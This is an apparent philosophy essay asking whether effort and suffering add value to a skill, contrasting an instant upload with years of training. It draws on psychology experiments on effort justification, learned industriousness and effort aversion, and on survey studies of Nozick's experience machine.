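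Swenson thinks a pain consists of a sensation together with the person's reaction to it, including her fear, her wishes and what she takes the pain to mean. He notes that most philosophers instead think the badness of a pain lies in the sensation alone. Suppose one person feels the first cut of a long operation without anaesthetic, and another slices through a tomato into his hand. The two sensations could be alike, but the patient's pain is much worse because it includes dread. Swenson thinks other theories go wrong by attributing a pain's badness to one element, such as its unpleasantness or the urge to get away from it, when all the elements together make it bad.

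This affects the comparison of painful learning and painful upload. If Anthony feels a burning in his legs and takes it as a sign that he is improving, he may suffer less than Neo would from the same burning caused by a cable. He may not suffer at all while he is absorbed in a fight, since, as Hare observes, a footballer can be concentrating too hard to notice a pain. A test that uses the four cases should therefore match the whole experience and not only the sensation. For the same reason, counting Anthony's bruises is a poor way to measure his suffering.

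Swenson's second reason for thinking pain is bad is that severe pain takes away people's control over their own bodies and thoughts, which he argues they need for everything that is good for them. In his example, someone holds a hand in a pot of water as it comes to the boil. The hand seems to pull itself out, and the person can't think about anything else. People certainly need this control for difficult work. A little discomfort may give Anthony something to overcome, but enough of it would stop him from training at all. So someone who values effort has a reason to want less pain even when the pain is not bad enough to outweigh the value of the effort.

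### What people learn by suffering

People also defend suffering by saying it taught them something. A man who has been seriously ill may be more patient afterwards, and better company for the sick. His suffering was instrumentally valuable, so it would have been a waste if he could have become just as patient and sympathetic without it.

Tillson's reply about the side benefits of learning the flute also applies to suffering. If people can say what they learned from suffering, a supplier could in principle add it to the data package. Klein thinks that a child with a loose tooth is learning to control her reactions to pain, and that an adult who keeps going over a loss may slowly find that he can bear it. These are abilities, which surgeons can insert in the thought experiment.

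Suffering can also make people work. In the utilitarian forum thread, Felix Felicis wrote that he became passive when he was comfortable, and that dissatisfaction and even pain drove him to achieve things. He valued the driven state more than the comfortable one, but added that the driven state depended on the hope of feeling less pain and more satisfaction. He seems to value the activity, and he might not mind if something pleasant drove him to it.

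Suffering may be the only way to learn what suffering is like. Someone who has never grieved can know a great deal about grief and still not know what it is like. That knowledge resembles knowing the streets of London, which requires having been there. A surgeon could insert an apparent memory of grief, but if the memory hurts, the upload includes some suffering, and if it doesn't, the person may still not know what grief is like.

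Even if people can learn what suffering is like only by suffering, the suffering is still a means to that knowledge, which does not make it valuable for its own sake. A person learns what toothache is like from the first one and almost nothing more from the second, yet a strict masochist would have to value the second as much as the first.

Someone could answer that living through grief and coming to understand it is good for its own sake, and that no upload could provide this good because the grief is part of it. This is the organic view again, and Moore's distinction still applies. He thinks compassion for real suffering is better, as a whole, than compassion for imaginary suffering, but that the real suffering makes the total bad. Parents often seem to agree with him. A woman who learned sympathy from a year of illness may think that sympathy is the best thing about her, but she would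 still not want her daughter to be ill for a year, though she may well want her to work hard at something.

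## What experiments show about effort and value

If people value effort as well as results, they should sometimes take a harder route to something they could get easily. Psychologists have traditionally expected the opposite. According to Clark Hull's 1943 law of least work, people and animals learn to take whichever of two routes to the same reward requires less work. Rats learn to avoid the more demanding arm of a maze, and people will accept a smaller payment to escape a demanding task. If training and the upload lead to the same skill, the law predicts that people will choose the upload.

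Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, accept this evidence but think it is incomplete. They review research in which people valued something more because they had worked for it, and some in which people sought out an activity because it was hard. The paradox is that people both avoid effort and value it. They also sort the findings by whether effort adds value after people have made it, while they are making it or before they start. This timing matters for uploads because a novice choosing between an upload and training hasn't done any of the work yet.

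A second distinction is between valuing the product of effort and valuing the effort itself. Inzlicht and his colleagues express it with a standard model of how people decide how hard to work:

expected value = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome) + value of effort.

The sum covers all possible outcomes, and most theorists treat the last term as a pure cost. Theorists can let effort add value in two ways. They can give each outcome a bonus, so that its value *V* becomes *V* + *w* × effort × *V*, where *w* is the weight the person gives to having worked for it. Or they can give effort a reward of its own, so that the value of effort is that reward minus its cost.

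Suppose, with invented numbers, that mastering kung fu is worth 10 to Anthony, that he puts in 5 units of effort, and that *w* is 0.1. Ignoring any negative value of the effort itself, the bonus raises the value of mastery to 15. But the same formula makes failure worse. If failing is worth −4 to someone who hardly tried, it is worth −6 to a classmate who worked as hard as Anthony and then fell ill. If effort instead has a positive value of 6 and a negative value of 4, it adds 2 for both of them, whether or not they succeed. Neo gets nothing extra on either version because he makes no effort. So a preference for Anthony's history over Neo's can't show which version is right, but people's feelings about the unlucky classmate might. Inzlicht and his colleagues say there is more evidence that people value the products of effort than that they value effort itself.

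### Liking what one has worked for

In a classic 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills studied women who were about to join a group discussion. According to *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation*, some had to read very embarrassing sexual material as an initiation, some read mildly embarrassing material, and others had no initiation. All of them then listened to a discussion about sexual behaviour in animals and rated it. The women with the more embarrassing initiation rated the group more highly than those with the mild one.

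Psychologists usually explain this result by effort justification, which means valuing something more because one has already worked or suffered for it. The idea comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A woman who has just humiliated herself to join a group doesn't want to think that the group is dull, and she can ease the discomfort by deciding that its discussion was interesting.

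Aronson and Mills varied embarrassment, though psychologists treat this as an experiment on effort. Reading obscene words aloud or in silence takes little work, but it can be very unpleasant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people come to value something more when they have suffered for it than that they value exertion. It also doesn't show that the women were strict masochists, because they came to like the group, not the embarrassment.

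Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely studied work more directly in *The IKEA Effect* (2012), named after the furniture that customers assemble at home. In *Doing it the Hard Way*, an episode of the podcast Hidden Brain, Inzlicht explains that people who built a plain storage box thought it was better than one an expert had built and wanted more money for it, even though the things people build for themselves are often imperfect.

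This resembles the comparison of Neo and Anthony, because the boxes are of the same kind and differ in how they came to exist. But a person who builds a box may be proud of having made it, however easy it was. To show that effort adds value, researchers would have to compare people who had put different amounts of work into building the same box. They would also have to ask people who hadn't built it, because Anthony's admirers did not train with him, while the people who overvalued the boxes had built them.

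According to the review by Inzlicht and his colleagues, people also save more of the money they worked for than of a windfall, and give less of it away. Economists call persisting with a project because of the work already put into it the sunk cost effect. A student who hates her law degree may finish it because she has already done two years, although she can't get those years back whether she finishes or not.

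Effort does not always have this effect. People who are paid enough for an unpleasant task are less likely to revalue it, since they already have the money as a reason for doing it. People value a goal less when it takes more effort than they are willing to make, and effort that comes to nothing can be especially disappointing. In an experiment reported in *Deriving Mental Energy From Task Completion*, people who had done a very effortful task were in a worse mood than those who had done an easy one (averaging 4.45 against 4.99 on the researchers' scale) and felt slightly less competent. The researchers suggest that the work was harder than the participants had expected and frustrated them.

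Results from brain studies are mixed too. In several studies that Inzlicht and his colleagues cite, areas that respond to reward were more active when people succeeded after hard work than after easy work. But *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* measured an electrical signal that follows a reward and found no significant difference in it between people given more and less effortful tasks.

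### What locusts have in common with students

Self-perception is another explanation, besides effort justification, of why people like what they have worked for. People often learn about their own attitudes by watching what they do, much as they learn about other people's. Someone who notices that she has spent every weekend for a year restoring a boat may conclude that she must love it. She can reach that conclusion without having felt any discomfort or wanting to justify the time she spent.

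A third comes from research on animals. Rats value food more when it follows hard work than when the same food follows easy work, judging by how often they press a lever or lick. Researchers have found similar effects in pigeons, starlings and locusts. Dissonance seems an unlikely explanation for the effect in locusts. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which reviews research on pigeons, asks whether animals have beliefs at all, and whether they care if their behaviour matches them. The discomfort of dissonance may even be social, since people don't want others to think they are hypocrites.

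Researchers who study animals therefore tend to explain the effect by contrast. Work leaves an animal tired or hungry, so food improves its state more than it would if the animal were already comfortable, just as a chair feels better after a day's walking than after a morning on the sofa. In a closely related account, the animal learns a food's value from the state it was in when it found the food, and it still values the food that way after the state has passed.

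According to the contrast theory, any unpleasant state should make what follows seem better, so pain should work as well as exertion. Among the four imagined routes to kung fu, an agonising upload should then leave someone more pleased with his skill than a painless one would. Effort justification suggests the same, provided he chose the agony. But neither theory implies that he would choose it if he could have the painless version, so people's satisfaction afterwards is a poor guide to whether they want suffering.

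There is another reading of the initiation experiment. *Counterfinality* proposes that when a means to one goal damages another goal, people think the means must be especially effective. Humiliation conflicts with the goal of avoiding embarrassment, so a woman who accepts it assumes it is a good way to get something worthwhile. Many people think this way about medicine when they trust a bitter syrup more than a sweet one. If they think the same way about learning, they may doubt that a painless upload could teach kung fu. Their reaction to Neo would then come from doubting premise 1, that both routes end in the same skill, rather than from valuing effort.

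### Choosing the hard way beforehand

All these explanations concern things people have already worked or suffered for. Evidence that people value effort in advance is scarcer, and much of it concerns charity. In one experiment on the martyrdom effect, people donated more to a cancer charity when the fundraiser was a five-mile run than when it was a picnic. In another, participants gave more money to a pool that benefited the whole group if contributing meant holding their hands in ice water.

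Changing the length of the run seemed to make little difference to donations, however, so Inzlicht and his colleagues suggest that what matters is whether there is any effort at all. A defender of struggle needs to say roughly the same about learning to drive, since she prefers 67 hours to none but does not want 670. But a sponsored run also shows other people that the runner cares about the cause, which a picnic or a skill learned in private would not do.

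The effect also weakened when people could see an easy alternative. They were less willing to join a gruelling fundraiser if they had an obvious, effortless way to raise money for the same charity, apparently because the effort then felt pointless. An upload would be a similar alternative to training. If people treated skills as they treat charities, the cable would make years of practice less attractive and admiration for Anthony harder to explain. The finding also fits von Kriegstein's view that effort adds nothing to an achievement when the person thinks it unnecessary.

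Many animal species will work for food when they could get the same food without working, a habit known as contra-freeloading. Since the food is identical, only the effort differs. But the animal might be learning something useful about where to find food, or it might be bored. It also gives up very little by pressing a lever for a pellet it could have picked up from a dish, whereas Anthony gave up several years.

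### Learning to like effort

Effort may become attractive because it is so often rewarded. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Eisenberger began to develop the theory of learned industriousness, which applies Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioning to effort. A dog that hears a bell before every meal comes to respond to the bell. If hard work regularly comes before a reward, the feeling of working hard may also become welcome, or at least less unwelcome. *Training Willpower* describes how this should spread from one activity to others, because the feeling of effort in a new task leads a person to expect a large reward at the end.

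In one experiment, five rats had to run back and forth in an alley five times for each reward, while another five had to do it only once. Later, when the rats had to press a lever instead, those that had worked harder in the alley also worked harder at the lever. Similarly, college students and older children rewarded for demanding tasks persisted longer at unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones.

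More recent experiments test whether people come to value effort itself. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, argue that they do, so people can learn to seek out mental work. *An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort* (2024), by Hause Lin, Andrew Westbrook, Frank Fan and Inzlicht, also supports learned industriousness. But people who are willing to work may still do it grudgingly. Eisenberger measured what animals and people did, and a rat may press a lever harder without enjoying it.

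Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025), in *The pleasure of effort*, looked for signs of enjoyment in people's faces. They rewarded some of their 194 participants according to their effort on a mental task, then gave everyone another task with no reward. During the second task they recorded activity in the zygomaticus major, the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile. Participants previously rewarded for effort showed a stronger response after working hard. Because the response came after the exertion, it could express satisfaction at having worked hard more than pleasure in the work.

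People also differ in how much they like effort to begin with. Psychologists call a lasting tendency to enjoy thinking hard "need for cognition", and people who have a lot of it require less payment to do so. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, based on 3,323 people, identifies a separate trait, a tendency to find meaning in pushing oneself. This trait was about as stable over time as industriousness and was also related to wellbeing. There may therefore be no single answer to whether people value effort, and some would probably miss the training far more than others.

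### Ten seconds of nothing

Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht (2023), in *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?*, had people choose repeatedly between about ten seconds of effort and about ten seconds of idleness. In the hardest task, four digits appeared one at a time and participants had to add three to each, so that 1729 became 4052. In the Stroop task, they saw a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "red" in green letters, and had to report the colour of the letters. No option brought any extra reward.

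The table gives the average share of choices that went to the more effortful option. Where there are several figures, each is from a different study.

| More effortful option | Alternative | Share choosing effort |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 to each digit | Adding 1 to each digit | 39% |
| Adding 3 | Doing nothing | 60%, 58% |
| Adding 1 | Doing nothing | 50%, 49%, 46% |
| Adding a number that varied from 1 to 4 | Doing nothing | 55% |
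| Stroop task, online | Doing nothing | 54% |
| Stroop task, online | Watching the computer do it | 63%, 67% |
| Counting pictures | Looking at the same pictures | 59%, 51% |
| Stroop task, in the laboratory | Doing nothing | 40% |

People avoided the harder of two sums but preferred it to a blank screen. They were less keen to choose the easy sum over the blank screen, perhaps because it was nearly as dull as doing nothing. Wu and her colleagues pooled the 12 main studies and found a slight preference for effort over doing nothing.

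That preference disappeared under some other rules for deciding whose answers to count, although people still didn't avoid effort overall. The rules matter because the researchers dropped almost half of the people they recruited. As many as 780 had admitted to doing something else during the study, such as looking at their phones, and they may have been the people who most disliked both options. Participants also chose effort less often as time went on. In the laboratory study, which had only 39 participants, they split their first 25 choices evenly, but across all 100 choices they favoured doing nothing.

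Wu and her colleagues considered whether people worked because they felt they should earn their fee. In two of the studies they paid some participants 50 per cent more than others, but the better-paid participants didn't choose effort significantly more often. Nor did participants who cared more about making a good impression. The researchers conclude that boredom, like effort, is unpleasant, and sometimes more so.

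If so, these choices reveal little about uploads. Anthony could have used the cable to learn kung fu in seconds and then done whatever he liked, so skipping the training would not have meant years in front of a blank screen. The comparison with watching the computer is more relevant, because the same Stroop problems were solved either way, and people still chose to solve them themselves about two-thirds of the time. Wu and her colleagues wonder whether people wanted to feel that they were the ones acting. Nozick similarly objected that his machines would live people's lives for them. But none of the options in these studies gave anyone a skill worth having.

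### More meaning, less pleasure

People may value effort without enjoying it. On Hidden Brain, Inzlicht describes an experiment in which one group added three to each digit of a four-digit number. Another group added zero, so they only had to remember and repeat the number. Both tasks were pointless, yet people found the harder one more important and more meaningful. In some cases they also felt they were learning or mastering something.

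Aidan Campbell, Yiyi Wang and Inzlicht report six studies of this kind, with 2,883 participants, in *Experimental Evidence That Exerting Effort Increases Meaning* (2025). People found tasks more meaningful when they worked harder at them or only imagined doing so. They also found writing tasks that involved ChatGPT, a chatbot that can write the text for its user, more meaningful when they put in more effort of their own. Using a chatbot is closer to what Tillson calls outsourcing than to an upload, since the user does not gain the ability to write.

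The result for imagined effort matters for the upload case because a person who thinks about Neo and Anthony is also imagining effort she hasn't made, so a bias that works only on past effort cannot affect her. But Campbell and his colleagues asked about the meaning of tasks, and a task can be meaningful without its product being worth more, as Bradford would say of Anthony's training.

Inzlicht and his colleagues also gave people a list of 40 to 50 everyday activities, such as bathing, going to a party and doing taxes. The more effortful people thought an activity was, the less pleasure and the more meaning they said they got from it. In *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life*, Campbell, Depow and colleagues (2025) extended this research to free time in five studies with 2,569 people. They suggest that demanding hobbies could replace some of the purpose people now find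 in work.

Ratings of everyday activities can't show that effort makes them meaningful, since people may work hardest at what already matters to them. Looking after a sick child is exhausting, but the meaning surely comes from the child. The experiments with digits avoid this problem because nobody cares about the sums. But someone who has just spent time adding threes has a reason to say it was worthwhile. Inzlicht himself suspects that some of the meaning people see in hard experiences is "revisionist history", in which they persuade themselves afterwards that the effort was worth it.

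### Is effort unpleasant in itself?

If effort is always unpleasant, choosing it for its own sake is close to choosing something bad. To test whether effort is always unpleasant, David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) combined 170 studies, with 4,670 participants from 29 countries, in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*. Across the studies, participants did 358 different tasks, from using virtual reality to testing equipment, then rated their mental effort and how bad they felt on the same questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index.

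Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect* reports a strong link between effort and bad feeling, with a coefficient of 0.85 and a standard error of 0.06. David and her colleagues also tested 15 features of the tasks and participants that might weaken the link. Only region mattered, with effort feeling somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America. They conclude that mental effort is inherently aversive.

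Bijleveld has suggested that learning could explain both the Asian result and the popularity of chess. According to Popular Science's *Study confirms that thinking hard is unpleasant*, he notes that high school students in Asian countries tend to spend more time on schoolwork, so they may get used to mental exertion early. Chess players may likewise have learned that thinking hard can bring rewards. On this view, they play for those rewards despite the effort.

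The psychologist Nathalie André, Roy Baumeister, Guido Gendolla and Michel Audiffren (2026) take the opposite side in *Do people really avoid effort?*. André explains in Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion* that they see effort as a neutral cost, like spending money. People don't hate paying for things, but they hate paying for nothing, and they likewise avoid effort that leads nowhere or outweighs its benefits. *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle*, which is about exercise, defends a similar view and denies that people are inherently lazy.

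André and her co-authors argue that effort isn't inherently unpleasant, because if it were, even infants would avoid it. Instead, 10-month-olds who watch an adult keep trying at something difficult try harder too. At about six, children smile more after succeeding at a hard task than at an easy one. André and her colleagues also point out that animals and adults prefer the easier route only when the rewards are equal. They believe that effort becomes truly unpleasant in some disorders in which the brain's dopamine system is less active than usual.

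The infants' behavior shows that effort doesn't put everybody off, but not that it feels neutral, since a baby may want a toy enough to put up with some frustration. The comparison with money doesn't fit the smiling six-year-olds well, since people aren't usually happier with a coat because it cost more. If children enjoy a success more because it was hard, effort seems to add something, as Inzlicht and his colleagues claimed.

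David's evidence has limits too. The people in her studies were mostly doing tasks that researchers had assigned, and people often make more mistakes on tasks that demand more effort. Some of their frustration may have come from failing or from not having chosen the task. A chess player who chose her own opponent might report something different.

Both theories seem to favor the upload, so their disagreement matters less here. If mental effort is always unpleasant, Anthony endured years of unpleasantness that Neo avoided. If effort is neutral but people hate to waste it, Anthony's years of training look like a waste, because a cable provides the same skill in seconds. People who still prefer Anthony's history must either think the training gave him something besides the skill or value effort in a way that neither theory describes.

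### The debunking argument

Someone who is suspicious of the preference for Anthony's history could argue as follows:

1. People value things more when there is effort behind them, even if the effort made no difference to the things.
2. This tendency is why the upload seems worth less than the training.
3. So the fact that it seems worth less is no evidence that it is.

This is a debunking argument, which explains why people hold an opinion in a way that doesn't support it. If a wine tastes better to people who have seen a high price on the bottle, their praise is poor evidence that the wine is good. The argument would also weaken Bradford's case for the value of difficulty, because she relies on readers to feel that the unluckier of her two novelists has achieved something greater.

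The experiments support the first premise, at least for boxes and discussion groups, but the second is less secure. Effort justification, the best-known bias of this kind, applies to effort that people have already made. A reader who hears about Neo has not trained for years and has no sacrifice to defend. Self-perception can't affect her judgment because she has no past behaviour to draw conclusions from, and contrast can't affect it because she isn't exhausted when she makes up her mind. The same is true of a novice who refuses an upload. These three mechanisms therefore cannot fully explain why uploads seem worth less.

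They could explain some of the evidence, though. Matusov and his colleagues asked about a pill for things people had already learned, so everyone who refused it had already spent time learning them. The 121 refusals may therefore overstate how many people would turn down a pill for something they were about to learn. Effort justification could also explain why one participant valued repeating a school year only afterwards, and why Tillson's imagined surgeons object to their juniors' shortcut.

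The line between looking back and looking forward is also less sharp than it seems, because past effort can change how people expect to feel. In an experiment reported in *Work More, Then Feel More*, about 35 people wrote a slogan for an advertising contest, and the researchers got some of them to put in more effort than others. Those who had worked harder expected to be happier if their slogan won, with an average of 6.28 against 4.76. However, this was still their own effort, on the same slogan that might win.

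Learned association is a better candidate for the debunker. It works before and during effort, and it spreads from familiar tasks to new ones. People who practise more usually play better. *Against frictionless AI* cites research on "desirable difficulties", which shows that learners understand and remember more when they have to struggle to recall and reorganise what they are studying. Anyone who has been to school has had years to connect struggle with good results. They might feel that something is missing from Neo's kung fu even after being told that it is as good as Anthony's, just as someone can feel uneasy on a glass floor that she knows is safe.

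If this is the explanation, it could take two forms with different consequences. In one, people suspect that a skill gained without effort must be worse. That suspicion is sensible in everyday life but mistaken in the thought experiment, which assumes the skills are equal. The reaction to Neo would then be a mistake about the quality of his skills, and it would not be evidence about the value of effort.

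In the other form, people have come to value effort in its own right, as the participants who smiled after unpaid work may have. The debunking argument then defeats only half of its target, because learned industriousness would make premise 4, that effort or suffering adds value, true as a psychological claim. People would value effort, and the theory would explain how they came to do so. A woman who first played the violin to please her parents may now love playing it, and her original motive doesn't make that love less real.

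The ethical claim, that effort really is valuable, is easier to challenge. Researchers can train rats and students to work harder by rewarding them for pointless tasks, so people could come to value effort in this way whether or not it was really valuable. If the preference for Anthony comes from such training, the preference alone is weak evidence that his own training had final value. But the preference for ease is open to the same objection. Psychologists commonly trace it to a general tendency among animals to save energy, which would make the cable attractive whether or not training was good for people. If such origins discredit one preference, they discredit both, and people would have to decide by argument whether effort has value, as Bradford and her critics try to do.

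Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025), in *Effort paradox redux*, consider two further explanations that would help debunk the value people place on effort. People may feel good because they have succeeded and wrongly attribute the feeling to their effort. Or they may seek out effort only because it brings rewards, in which case there is no paradox and the law of least work still holds. The paper also offers an explanation more favorable to effort, that the conflict between avoiding and valuing it may be useful because it keeps people from doing too little or too much.

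### Two identical skills

None of these researchers let people choose between an easy and a hard way of acquiring the same skill. The studies of the IKEA effect compared boxes, the studies of contra-freeloading compared food, and Wu and her colleagues compared ways of spending ten seconds. Campbell and his colleagues came close when they asked people to imagine working harder, but they measured how meaningful the task was.

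Nobody can upload a skill, but researchers could approximate the comparison with a small one, such as reading an unfamiliar alphabet. They would need an easy method and a hard one that produced equal results, and they would have to test this some weeks later, because people often remember more after hard practice. They could then tell new volunteers that the methods work equally well and let them choose. Some volunteers would say before learning how much they would value the ability if they gained it by each method, and others would say how much they valued it only after they had learned it.

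If effort justification were the whole explanation, people would rate the hard method more highly only after using it. If learned association were responsible, they should also rate it more highly beforehand, especially if their past efforts had usually succeeded. The researchers could also make the easy method unpleasant without making it more work, for example by adding a loud noise. Volunteers who wanted the hard method but not the noisy one would be valuing effort rather than suffering.

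## Whether preferring to learn counts against hedonism

If people value effort for its own sake, as premise 4 says, they seem to want something besides pleasure, which is roughly what premise 5 concludes. But "hedonism" can refer to three different claims, and the preference for learning counts more strongly against some of them than others.

Facts about what people want can directly refute only psychological hedonism. If a person wants to earn a skill by her own work, and would want this however little pleasure it brought her, psychological hedonism is false of her.

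Hedonism about wellbeing is harder to refute in this way. Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s article on the experience machine, points out that most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake. An opponent of hedonism therefore needs a further premise, usually that when a great many people want something for its own sake, the best explanation is that it is good for its own sake.

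Hedonic maximisation can also be a goal for anyone who can influence what lives people will lead in the future. The preference for learning counts against this goal only if we add a premise about what should guide such choices, for example that people's wishes about their own lives matter even when granting them produces less pleasure. Someone who accepts that premise can reject the goal and still believe that only pleasure makes a life go well.

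### A ledger of pleasures

Suppose Nadia wants to play the cello in an amateur quartet. She can practise for 1,000 hours or upload the skill. The table gives invented numbers for the pleasure she would get from each choice, with negative numbers for displeasure. The last column is for a more elaborate upload, which the next part of the section describes.

| Source of pleasure or displeasure | Practice | Upload | Upload with added feelings |
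|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant practice | −300 | 0 | 0 |
| Absorption in the task | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Joy of discovery | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Playing in the quartet | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Pride | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Hours freed by the upload | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 450 | 650 |

On these figures, Nadia gets more pleasure from practice than from the ordinary upload, although she hates much of the practice. A hedonist can therefore say that she prefers to practise because she wants the most pleasure. The result depends heavily on how she would spend the hours she saved. Each is worth 0.05 in the table. If each were worth 0.2, because she would spend them with friends, the upload would total 600 and give her more pleasure than practice.

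Psychological hedonism says that people pursue what they expect to be pleasant, so it can explain a preference for learning whenever someone expects learning to bring more pleasure overall than an upload would. Nadia could overestimate how proud she will be, and her choice would still fit the theory.

Some evidence on effort makes this explanation harder to apply generally. Inzlicht and his colleagues found that people reported less pleasure, but more meaning, from activities they considered more effortful. A hedonist could also count the satisfaction of doing something meaningful. That is fair if people feel this satisfaction, but it has to be large enough to make up for the lower pleasure they report.

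### Pride without the work

Someone who cared only about how learning feels should be willing to get the same feelings another way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, rejects one such way in his essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and that they would be so much more fun than science that science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

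A reader of the essay doubted that the pill would work, because a person who felt the joy of an achievement would try to remember the achievement and find nothing. An upload could solve this problem by including a false memory. Suppose Nadia can have an upload that includes the joy of discovery, the pride, and a detailed memory of struggling for 1,000 hours, and she will never find out that the memory is false. This upload gives her more pleasure (650, in the last column of the table) than practising does.

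If Nadia accepts these figures and still chooses to practise, she is giving up 150 units of pleasure for something else, so pleasure alone can no longer explain her choice.

She may want to make the effort herself, or she may just dislike being deceived, and her choice doesn't show which. To find out, the supplier could offer her the pride and joy without the false memory, and tell her where they came from. The distinction doesn't matter to the argument against psychological hedonism, since truth and effort are both things other than pleasure.

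Nadia might also want the experience of struggling, which the upload only makes her remember. The supplier could instead produce all the sensations of practising, including the feeling of trying, without anything depending on her decisions, and add some extra pleasure at the end. If she would still rather practise, she wants something besides experience.

A psychological hedonist can say that Nadia refuses because the idea of a false memory upsets her now. People do sometimes choose this way, such as those Buscicchi mentions who avoid the dentist even though going would spare them pain later. But the supplier could offer to stop Nadia from being upset, too. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't enter a simulated world full of mindless copies of people even if he could take a pill to forget doing so. If someone refuses even then, the hedonist has to suppose that an unconscious desire for pleasure causes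 the refusal, and as Buscicchi says, this is unproven.

Another reader replied to Yudkowsky that if he values discovery for itself, valuing it must make him happy. This reply makes psychological hedonism true by definition. If whatever people choose counts as what makes them happy, no choice could show that they wanted something else, and the theory no longer predicts whether Nadia will take the upload.

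Yudkowsky himself argues that an act can bring happiness without being done only for happiness. If he takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, one result is less pain, but that may not be his only reason, or even his main one, since he also wants to finish the post. To reduce all values to happiness, one must show that happiness is the only consideration in every decision, not just that it is always a consideration or always the most important one. He credits this point to a paper by Sober and Wilson.

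In the first two columns of the ledger, practice gives Nadia 50 more units of pleasure than the ordinary upload, so her choice to practice fits hedonism. But it fits equally well with her wanting both the pleasure and to have earned her place in the quartet. Only a case where earning her place would not bring her more pleasure can decide between these explanations.

Yudkowsky thinks that full value requires both something real and somebody's enjoyment of it, so discovery without joy would lack part of its value. He would see no value in a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a locked room nobody ever enters. On this view, joyless practice would lack something too, and the best history would be one in which Nadia really worked and was glad of it.

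### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine is a similar offer, but for the whole of life. In the version from *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick asks whether the reader would enter it permanently. The machine can provide the felt pleasure of writing a great poem or of loving and being loved, and people inside won't remember entering it. Friendly beings from another galaxy look after the machines, and everyone else can use one too, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others.

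In the 1974 text, Nozick also imagines a result machine, which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. He objects that such machines live people's lives for them, and this objection would still apply if the result machine were combined with the transformation machine. After an upload, Nadia would still play every concert herself, so the objection could apply only to her learning.

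Philosophers long treated the experience machine as a decisive objection to hedonism. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, break the argument into steps. The first is that most reasonable people, when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, say they would choose reality over the machine. The second is that the best explanation of this choice is that reality matters to them for its own sake. These steps concern only what people want, so to refute hedonism about wellbeing, the argument needs a further premise that reality is good for people because it is real.

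The argument therefore depends on how many people would refuse, and on why. Since 2010, researchers have studied both in surveys.

### What the surveys found

Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students with no background in philosophy to imagine that a man came to their door and told them they had been in an experience machine all their lives, and to say whether they wanted to leave. Some students learned nothing about their lives outside, some heard that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and some heard that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

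In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2013) gave some first-year students Nozick's original scenario. Others read about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. They had to say whether life inside or outside the machine would now be best for Boris himself. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked the same question but made the two lives equally happy.

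Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared an experience machine to a pill that changes how people feel but leaves their view of the world intact. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers reported new surveys of Americans recruited online. One group considered entering a machine alone, while the other was told that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of contact whether or not the participant entered one.

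| Survey | Scenario | Participants | Share choosing reality or refusing the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original | 79 | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Short version of the machine | – | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Pill | – | 47% |
| De Brigard | Leaving the machine for an unknown life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leaving it for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leaving it for Monaco | 24 | 50% |
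| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | about 80 | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers | Entering alone | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers | Family and friends already in machines | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard explained his results by status quo bias, which the reversal test is meant to detect. If people cared mainly about reality, many more should have wanted to leave the machine. De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* and adds that people may be averse to risk. Weijers (2013) also considers status quo bias the best explanation of why people refuse Nozick's machine in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*. He cites research suggesting that people value a possible gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss, and anyone who enters the machine loses the life they know.

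The bias probably explains some of the refusals, but it is hard to say how many. De Brigard had only 24 students in each group and didn't test Nozick's original scenario on them, so the comparison with the 84 per cent relies on different people at a different university. His reversal also biases people towards the machine, as Rowland notes, because the machine has become the status quo.

Weijers's surveys allow a rough estimate of the effect of status quo bias. About 40 percentage points more people favoured the machine in the Boris case than in Nozick's original. Weijers attributes 16 of these points to clearing up distractions in the scenario, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing Boris's past equally between the machine and reality. Only the last change targets status quo bias alone, though choosing for a stranger should reduce it too. On these figures, the bias accounts for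 between 12 and 24 of the 40 points. Even the lower figure is uncertain. In an earlier run of the survey, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when his past was divided equally, against 45 of 93 when it wasn't, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

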